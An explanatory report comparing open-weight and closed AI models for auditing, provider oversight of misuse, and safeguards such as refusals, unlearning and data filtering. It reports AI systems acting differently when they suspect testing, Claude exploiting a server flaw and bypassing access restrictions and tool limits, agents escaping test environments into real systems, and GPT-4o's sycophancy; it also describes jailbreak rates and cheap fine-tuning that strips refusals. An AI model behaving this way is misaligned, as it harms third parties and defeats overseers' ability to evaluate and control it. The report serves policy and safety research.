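The misbehaviour rates in that example are invented, but Apollo Research and OpenAI have measured a real effect by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages where o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation because ordinary black-box access doesn't let a user edit the model's reasoning. Anyone can run this experiment on an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning.

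Evaluation awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. In one set of tests, UK AISI checked whether Claude models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. Opus 4.7 may be safer, but it is also one of the models that have speculated in writing about being tested. Partly for that reason, UK AISI advises caution about all these results.

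Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations and to any tools a company uses internally to suppress evaluation awareness. Apollo tests models for the leading labs and would benefit from this access, though the o3 result supports its case. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* likewise recommends that independent evaluators get standard terms of access, and that policymakers make sure models' reasoning stays readable.

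Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, thinks auditors can usually find a model's hidden goal if the model is aware of it, for example with white-box methods or by writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue. Taylor gave this as a personal view on the forum LessWrong. But this may not last. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

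### What researchers do with published weights

The best count of how researchers use open weights comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) covers eight families of open-weight language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. The sample included up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract. This gave 557 papers, counting a paper twice if it appeared under two families. In 258 of them (46%), the researchers did something that required the weights.

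It would be wrong to conclude that 46% of research with open-weight models needs the weights. Many of the other papers named a model without using it, and Miller and colleagues set aside papers that only sent prompts to one. The more useful figures describe what the 258 papers did:

| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
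| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Further general training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

The shares total more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Research with closed models was far less varied. In 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, the researchers sent prompts and read the replies. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's service. While they were working, OpenAI halved the amount of data a customer could upload for fine-tuning.

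Some researchers have used model weights to study safety without needing the developer's agreement. One team changed individual layers of a model and found that even a small edit to a particular layer could produce harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. Another made images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time, including one that broke its safeguards and one that extracted information from the conversation. Researchers in Singapore located the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for refusing harmful requests, then edited them to make the models harder to trick.

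Governments test open-weight models too. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, including open-source ones where relevant. Its later security tests covered GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has orders to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from adversary countries. The companies concerned are unlikely to help, but if they publish weights, the center can test the models on its own computers without revealing its questions to the developers.

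### Deeper access to closed models

A closed developer can give selected outsiders much of what a download gives everyone. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access so that companies, evaluators and governments could at least describe what an evaluator had received:

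| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 is at AL3 for access to the model but much closer to AL1 for information. The scale fits open-weight models awkwardly because it was designed for closed models, where a company tends to grant or withhold access and information together.

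The third factor Charnock and colleagues consider is how much time evaluators get, which has ranged from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers who download a model can study it for as long as they like, but they usually start on the day of release, when it is too late to keep the weights private. A closed developer can give evaluators the model earlier and delay the launch if they find something serious. It can also give them a version without the usual filters, which would otherwise hide what the model can do.

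Companies have security reasons for limiting access. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental leaks and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. Google supported their work, which considers only closed models. Some of the risks are well established. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that token probabilities can be enough to work out details of a model's architecture.

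Several remedies come from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not take them away. In another, specific to AI, an auditor writes a program that analyses activations or gradients, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results, so the auditor never holds a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access", and their table of audit methods shows that it supports every white-box technique except copying the weights. More advanced privacy tools would also protect the auditor's methods or prove that the developer ran the right model, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

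Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors examine the whole company as well as its models, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would read confidential records and interview staff, then publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on, much as financial auditors do. Because AI systems change often, each conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true.

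Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. The first would be the baseline for all frontier developers. It matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

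The proposal addresses a weakness of open weights, which is that researchers can't use them to learn about a company's internal decisions. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who is too strict may lose business. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, new ways of paying for audits, and a body to supervise the auditors. Until these safeguards exist, companies can influence an auditor they pay more easily than an academic who has downloaded a model.

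### How much access an audit needs

More access helps with some questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much auditors gain from access to a model's internals, from data (the number of queries) and from computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and recorded how well the networks did on three tasks with different combinations of these resources.

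The first task was to estimate how differently a simple model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals barely helped, because the difference is in the outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. A hospital can use an API to check whether its system gives shorter explanations to older patients.

The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They did better as they saw more of the model's internals. Auditors of an open-weight model can avoid this problem by running the model themselves.

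The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by AUROC, which is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the approximate averages:

| What the auditor sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
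|---|---|---|
| Text, with or without token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus activations from the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor looking for lies does almost as well with 3,000 conversations and no activations as with 100 conversations and activations from a single layer. In a negotiation, a closed developer that refuses to reveal internals could therefore offer more queries instead. Activations from further inside the model added very little for most models, which suggests that the auditor might not need full access.

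However, these lies were easy to detect because the researchers had instructed the models to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same detectors on other kinds of lies, the average score for auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure, the detectors for two of the models performed close to chance. Extra access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors learned features of the training lies that the new lies lacked. An auditor with white-box access can therefore still miss a deceptive model.

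Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier contest in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

### What the public learns from a closed developer

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes things that Claude did without permission during tests and internal use. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also bypassed restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state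 and local agencies in the United States.

Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. It had told the agencies and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It left out details for the same reason. These reasons are respectable, and a company that wanted to hide its failures could have published nothing. But the public has only Anthropic's word for how serious the cases were and whether the list is complete.

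If Claude's weights had been public, researchers could have given the model similar tasks and watched what it did, but they could not have found out what it had already done on Anthropic's computers. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Weights help most with auditing, while investigating an incident requires records held by whoever ran the model.

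An earlier case shows that a company's own search can miss serious incidents. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

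Outside researchers who keep their own records of a test can publish their findings before the developer does. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published its account in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The incident also shows that outside testing can cause harm. UK AISI paused its riskiest security tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Someone testing a downloaded model at home might take none of those precautions.

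A company can keep control of an outside investigation into its own systems. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers conducted the only external inquiry. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

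### Whether publication brings scrutiny

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that more people looking at code will find more of its faults. Publishing a model's weights makes similar scrutiny possible but does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out.

Researchers study some open-weight models far more than others. Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 both came out in April 2024. Among papers with at least two citations, Miller and colleagues found 226 that named Llama 3 and 11 that named Phi-3. They searched for Llama 3 papers three months after they searched for Phi-3 papers, which explains part of the difference but hardly a twentyfold one. A hospital that picks a little-known open-weight model shouldn't assume that anyone has checked it.

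Researchers in the CSET sample mainly fine-tuned models for new tasks or made them cheaper to run, rather than scrutinizing them. Only about 70 of the 258 papers examined a model's internals, and many of those had aims other than safety. Improving a model can reveal its faults, but a team fine-tuning Llama 2 for chemistry has no particular reason to look for a backdoor.

Hardware limits outside scrutiny of the largest open-weight models, which most need it. Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, so researchers could run them on one chip or a few. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the largest of those. Few university groups can run it, let alone record its activations or fine-tune it.

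Some findings from open-weight models also hold for closed ones. One team showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples weakened the safeguards of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another found that both an open-weight Llama model and GPT-3 failed to learn that B is A when trained on statements of the form "A is B". Both teams could test the closed models because OpenAI sold access to fine-tuning.

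Other findings from open-weight models may not hold for closed ones. In the lie-detection study, auditors who saw only text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, even though both are open-weight models of similar size. The difference between either of them and a frontier closed model could easily be larger, and a stronger model may also be better at noticing tests. Research on open-weight models is still the main way to develop audit methods in public. Goyal and colleagues could compare every level of access only because they had the weights. But before anyone relies on those methods for Claude Fable 5.2, someone with access to its internals has to test them on that model.

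Finally, an open-weight developer may give outsiders little besides the model. None of the eight families in the CSET study came with open pretraining data, and the data behind Kimi K3 is undisclosed. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, but it does publish a system card (a long report on a model's abilities and risks) with each release and a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders therefore need documentation even when they can download a model. These examples don't show that open developers document less in general, since closed ones also keep their training data secret and some open ones publish nearly everything. Brundage and colleagues propose company-wide audits for developers of frontier systems, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The audits would therefore apply to Moonshot and Amazon as well as to Anthropic, OpenAI and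 Google.

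## What a provider can supervise, correct and withdraw

An outside auditor studies a model for a few days or weeks, but the company that serves the model handles every request, so it can look for misuse as it happens and change the system the same day. Publishing weights weakens this oversight. How much protection people lose depends on how many users still go through a company's servers and how well the company was supervising them.

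### One request through a closed service

Suppose a criminal asks a closed model to write software for breaking into the hospital's network. The provider has several chances to stop them:

1. The provider checks the account. It may ask for a payment card or proof of identity, and it may refuse customers from some countries.
2. An input filter, often a smaller AI model, scores the request for signs of harm. The provider can block a high-scoring request or send it to a less capable model.
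3. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down such requests.
4. An output filter checks the reply before the criminal receives it. The provider can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks the output as AI-generated.
5. The provider logs the exchange. Software searches the logs for suspicious patterns, such as an account that probes hundreds of companies' servers, and passes the worst cases to human investigators.
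6. The provider responds. It can warn the user, close the account, or tell the police and other companies. If the model itself is at fault, engineers can change the filters or the weights, or withdraw the model.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If the two filters and the model's training each independently missed one harmful request in five, only 0.8% (0.2³) would get past all three. Real layers are less independent, since a criminal who poses as a security tester may fool the filters and the model with the same story.

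The provider also knows less about its users than this chain suggests. Many people use a model through another company's product, such as office software or a customer-support system, so the provider's customer is that company. Some intermediaries operate without the provider's permission. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) catalogues 513 open-source projects that draw free inference from 64 AI services by 1,588 routes. When such a project passes on other people's requests, the provider's account checks apply to the project, not to those people.

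### Who can act once the weights are public

After publication, each step depends on who runs the model:

| Step | The original developer hosts it | An outside company hosts it | The user runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer | Host | No provider |
| Input and output filters | Developer | Host, if it installs them | User, if they want them |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present, unless someone has altered the weights | Present until the user removes them |
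| Logs and review | Developer | Host | User only |
| Warning or ban | Developer, on its own service | Host, on its own service | Nobody |
| Repair | Developer, for all its customers at once | Host, when it installs the new version | User, if they install it |
| Withdrawal | Developer can stop serving the model | Host can stop serving the model | Nobody |

The OpenRouter rankings suggest that a great deal of open-weight use goes through outside companies. These companies can filter and log requests much as OpenAI does.

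A company that hosts an open-weight model may choose not to add safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that businesses using its open-weight models will sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's own services. These safeguards annoy some legitimate customers, and a host that skips them can charge less because it doesn't pay for filters and investigators. Bans are also weaker on an open-weight model. A scammer banned by OpenAI from GPT-6.2 Astra needs a new account or a different model, while one banned by Moonshot from Kimi K3.1 Pro can take the same prompts to another host or download the weights.

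Customers can also rent chips from a cloud company and load the weights themselves. The cloud company knows who is paying but doesn't normally read the prompts. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Egan and Heim argue that the US government should make computing providers verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers another check, in which the cloud company looks for unusual patterns of computation without reading any text. A customer searching enormous amounts of code for security flaws might stand out this way, but so would a software company checking its own code. Nobody knows whether dangerous uses will need enough computing power to look unusual.

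Hugging Face and similar sites that distribute model weights can also intervene. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point" even for models that people run on their own machines, because it combines storage, file conversion and links to the software that loads models. Such a site could ask for identification before a download or remove a harmful version. It can do little about copies that people have already downloaded, and it has trouble tracking copies that they upload again. Tse and colleagues note that when people modify a model and upload the result, the original restrictions on use don't reliably carry over.

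These intermediaries give governments and developers some influence over most users of open-weight models, but the people with the strongest reasons to avoid supervision are also the most likely to run their own copy. The original developer can infer a little about what these people are probably doing by studying abuse on its own hosted service or examining the modified versions that others publish.

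### A model that OpenAI withdrew and one it couldn't

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of control with two OpenAI releases from 2025, an update to the closed model GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

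OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Every ChatGPT user got the correction without doing anything.

In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. That is far too many copies to trace, although the number of users is lower because a company may download the same files for different machines. OpenAI acknowledged before anyone had downloaded the model that a determined attacker could retrain it for harm, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

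Casper and colleagues don't report a fault in gpt-oss-120b as serious as the one in GPT-4o, so the example compares what OpenAI could do about each model, not how dangerous the models were. If someone had found a similar fault, OpenAI could have published corrected weights and asked people to switch, but each hosting company and each hospital running its own copy would have had to install them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that a closed host can apply a fix for everyone, while an open-weight developer can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it. In the meantime, products built on the model inherit its flaws.

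The GPT-4o case shows a risk of central control as well as a benefit. OpenAI could remove the bad version from everyone's account within days, but the same control had let it put that version there. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have received a bad update overnight, though it would have had to notice for itself if its version turned out to be harmful.

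Withdrawing an open-weight model can be partly effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful version obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Withdrawal should work better for very large models. If Hugging Face and the main hosts all dropped Kimi K3, most people would lose it in practice because they don't have the hardware to run it themselves, but a criminal group or an intelligence service with a suitable server would keep it. A model that fits on a laptop could go on circulating indefinitely.

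### Misuse that providers have caught

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on customers they have banned, and these are the best public evidence that provider oversight finds real misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In each case, Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies.

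One of these customers appears to have been a Russian espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It had built a system of AI agents that tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote the software until none of them detected it. Anthropic could describe the group's tools, its targets and how it redirected hotel guests' internet traffic because so much of the work had gone through Claude. If the group had used a downloaded model, investigators would have had to reconstruct this from the victims' computers.

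OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes more ordinary crime, such as a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that was likely defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The group used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between supervisors and staff, and estimate how much money it could take from each victim. A few users identified themselves as scam workers, and at least one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

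Cases like these are a poor basis for judging the detection rate because the companies choose which ones to publish, and Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel rather than typical. A count of banned accounts also omits everyone who was never caught, and careful criminals don't reveal their occupation to ChatGPT. Anthropic reports that none of its misuse cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation, and it credits their extra safeguards with keeping hackers away. That may be right, but Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic's figures would be the same if it had failed to notice misuse of these models.

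Detection sometimes begins outside the AI company. OpenAI started investigating a second Cambodian operation after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). WhatsApp could have sent a similar tip about scammers using a downloaded model, but no provider could have closed their accounts or looked up their other activity.

### Misuse that gets past them

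Someone who knows how can easily get around account checks. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably Chinese, that connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They generated comments and cartoons for fake American social media accounts before OpenAI banned the groups. In another of Anthropic's cases, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account belonged to a legitimate customer, so checking the customer's identity would not have exposed the attackers.

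Attackers using AI can do a lot of damage in three weeks. One of the group's break-ins at a software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Closing an account prevents the next attack but doesn't recover stolen records.

Filters and refusals also fail against persistent attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half the time. The figure comes from developers' own tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and it covers prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input designed to make the model ignore its safeguards. Attackers' success rates fell slightly over that period, so newer models may do better.

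The number of attempts makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeded with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives *p* ≈ 6.7%. An attacker whose account the provider closes after three attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. With fifty attempts the chance would be 97%. Attempts aren't really independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some safeguards hold against a whole family of tricks. But the calculation shows why logging and banning are worth having even when filters are leaky: a closed provider can notice the failed attempts and cut the attacker off. Someone with a downloaded model can keep trying for as long as they like, and usually has easier ways to remove its refusals.

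Closed labs' supervision of their own systems is also imperfect. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several weaknesses in the system OpenAI was using by 21 July to monitor AI agents inside the company.

Even when every step works, the user may carry on without the provider. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user also described teams that ran open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but it found matching hashtags and cartoons online. Hardly anyone had seen them, and the most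 popular cartoon it found on one site had 108 views.

The refusal therefore didn't stop the campaign, and open-weight models may have helped the teams work without ChatGPT. OpenAI still learned a lot from the user's reports, which described more than a hundred tactics for harassing dissidents. Investigators traced several of these tactics to real accounts. Nobody would have received this information if the user had run Qwen locally.

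### The privacy objection

The same case shows how much a provider can learn about a user. OpenAI's investigators read the user's plans and drafts and worked out who the employer probably was. Few people will sympathise with this user, but similar logs could expose a journalist's sources or the medical history in a patient's discharge letter. If a provider keeps conversations for its investigators, thieves can also steal them and governments can demand them.

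Privacy law can restrict monitoring even where it is technically possible. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules and others. *Beyond Training* adds that the conflict is sharper for inference than for training. Monitoring individual requests shows a regulator what people are asking, rather than what a company is building.

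The usual reply is that software can do most of the monitoring. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes an automated system that would scan requests and keep logs for inspection only when a highly precise test indicated a particular kind of misuse, so the provider wouldn't store the nurse's letters and nobody would read them.

Precision is hard to achieve when misuse is rare. Imagine a service with ten million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. It would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so over 99% of the requests that investigators reviewed would be harmless. For even half of them to be dangerous, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about nine harmless requests in a million.

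Deleting everything else also makes misuse harder to detect. A request to polish a status report looks harmless unless it is read alongside the plan for a covert campaign that the same user submitted two weeks earlier. A provider that judges each request separately and then deletes it would miss many of the operations in the threat reports. It could keep all logs for a short time, or keep them longer only for accounts that have already triggered a warning, but either policy will leave some innocent people's conversations on file.

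For some users the reply isn't good enough, however well the system works. A hospital may have a legal duty to keep patients' records in the building, and a dissident has good reason not to trust any company's promise to delete data. Such users can get the privacy they need by running an open-weight model themselves, but the fake dating service could get the same privacy that way.

### What a developer gives up

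A developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to see how people use their copies, to cut off a dangerous user, to repair every copy and to take the model back. A closed developer can still restrict or block access to its model, at least "in theory", as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) puts it. How much harm this prevents depends on what the developer does in practice, and on what its users do next. A rough estimate is

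share of misuse prevented = *d* × (1 − *s*)

where *d* is the share of misuse that the provider detects in time and *s* is the share of those users who then manage just as well with something else. If a provider caught 60% of misusers in time and half of them switched successfully to another model, it would prevent 30% of the misuse. If better open-weight models raised the share who switched to 80%, the same provider with the same staff would prevent only 12%. Neither number is known for any real service. The threat reports show that *d* is above zero, and the Takaichi case shows that *s* is too.

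A closed provider can at least raise *d* while its model is in use. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Those changes could protect every ChatGPT user from a similar failure in the next update. OpenAI could apply a similar lesson from gpt-oss-120b to a later release, but the copies already downloaded will stay as they are unless their owners change them.

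## Safeguards that remain after weights are published

Filters around a hosted model stay on the host's servers, so any protection in a downloaded copy has to be in the weights. The model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests, or it may lack the knowledge to answer them. Anyone with the weights can easily remove the refusals. Adding the missing knowledge is harder, but often still not very difficult.

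### Refusing and not knowing

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes an enormous amount of general text. Refusals come later, when the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of requests to turn down. This changes how the model responds to a dangerous question, but most of the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the weights. Roughly,

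P(useful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct, if it complies)

Refusal training reduces how often a model answers dangerous questions, and a lack of knowledge reduces how often its answers are correct. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous questions but could answer 80% of them correctly, it gives a useful answer 0.8% of the time. Someone who retrains it to comply raises that to 80% without teaching it any science. If the model had never learned the subject, the same retraining would produce mostly wrong answers.

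Retraining a model to comply with unsafe requests is cheap and well documented. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b this way, its refusals of such requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Once one person publishes a retrained model, others can download it without repeating the work.

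Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that trains a model on its own discharge letters should therefore test the model's refusals again afterwards.

### Removing knowledge after training

Some developers try to make a finished model forget a subject, a process called unlearning. One common method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled activations while other text produces the usual ones. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. Both can make a model answer badly on the chosen subject and normally on others.

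These defences usually fail when someone fine-tunes the model again. Their developers often report that the defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But when other teams test them, according to Casper and colleagues, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The defences probably fail because unlearning blocks the model's use of the knowledge but leaves much of it in place, so a little training brings it back.

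Published results are also hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main test of this approach, compares models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data without documents related to biological threats.

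To filter the data, O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for words from a list of specialised terms. The strictest version discarded any document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

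Deep Ignorance tested models trained on data filtered to remove material on dangerous biology. It used exam questions on specialised biology that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice exam, so the study dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

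O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, so fine-tuning on the hospital's letters would probably not undo filtering by accident.

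Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on a new set of biology questions when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both hostile fine-tuning and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply for single facts but a weaker one for a long project, where the hard part may be knowing what to search for and how the pieces fit together. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues expect that a model trained on a subject may likewise search better than one that was not, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

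### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The 305 million tokens used to attack the filtered models amount to less than 0.06% of their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more, but they think the real obstacle is getting good training data. The collection they used has 24,453 documents, and other researchers spent more than $200,000 creating it and related collections and tests. Truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble.

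That obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text, and trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights without any virus proteins. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved between the smallest and largest sizes only 36% as much as unfiltered models did on viruses, but 99% as much on everything else. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even at the largest size. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

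Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning quickly restored some of the knowledge filtered out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. With open-weight models, only access to the data can be restricted, and this works only for data that hasn't already spread.

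### Larger models and stronger methods in 2026

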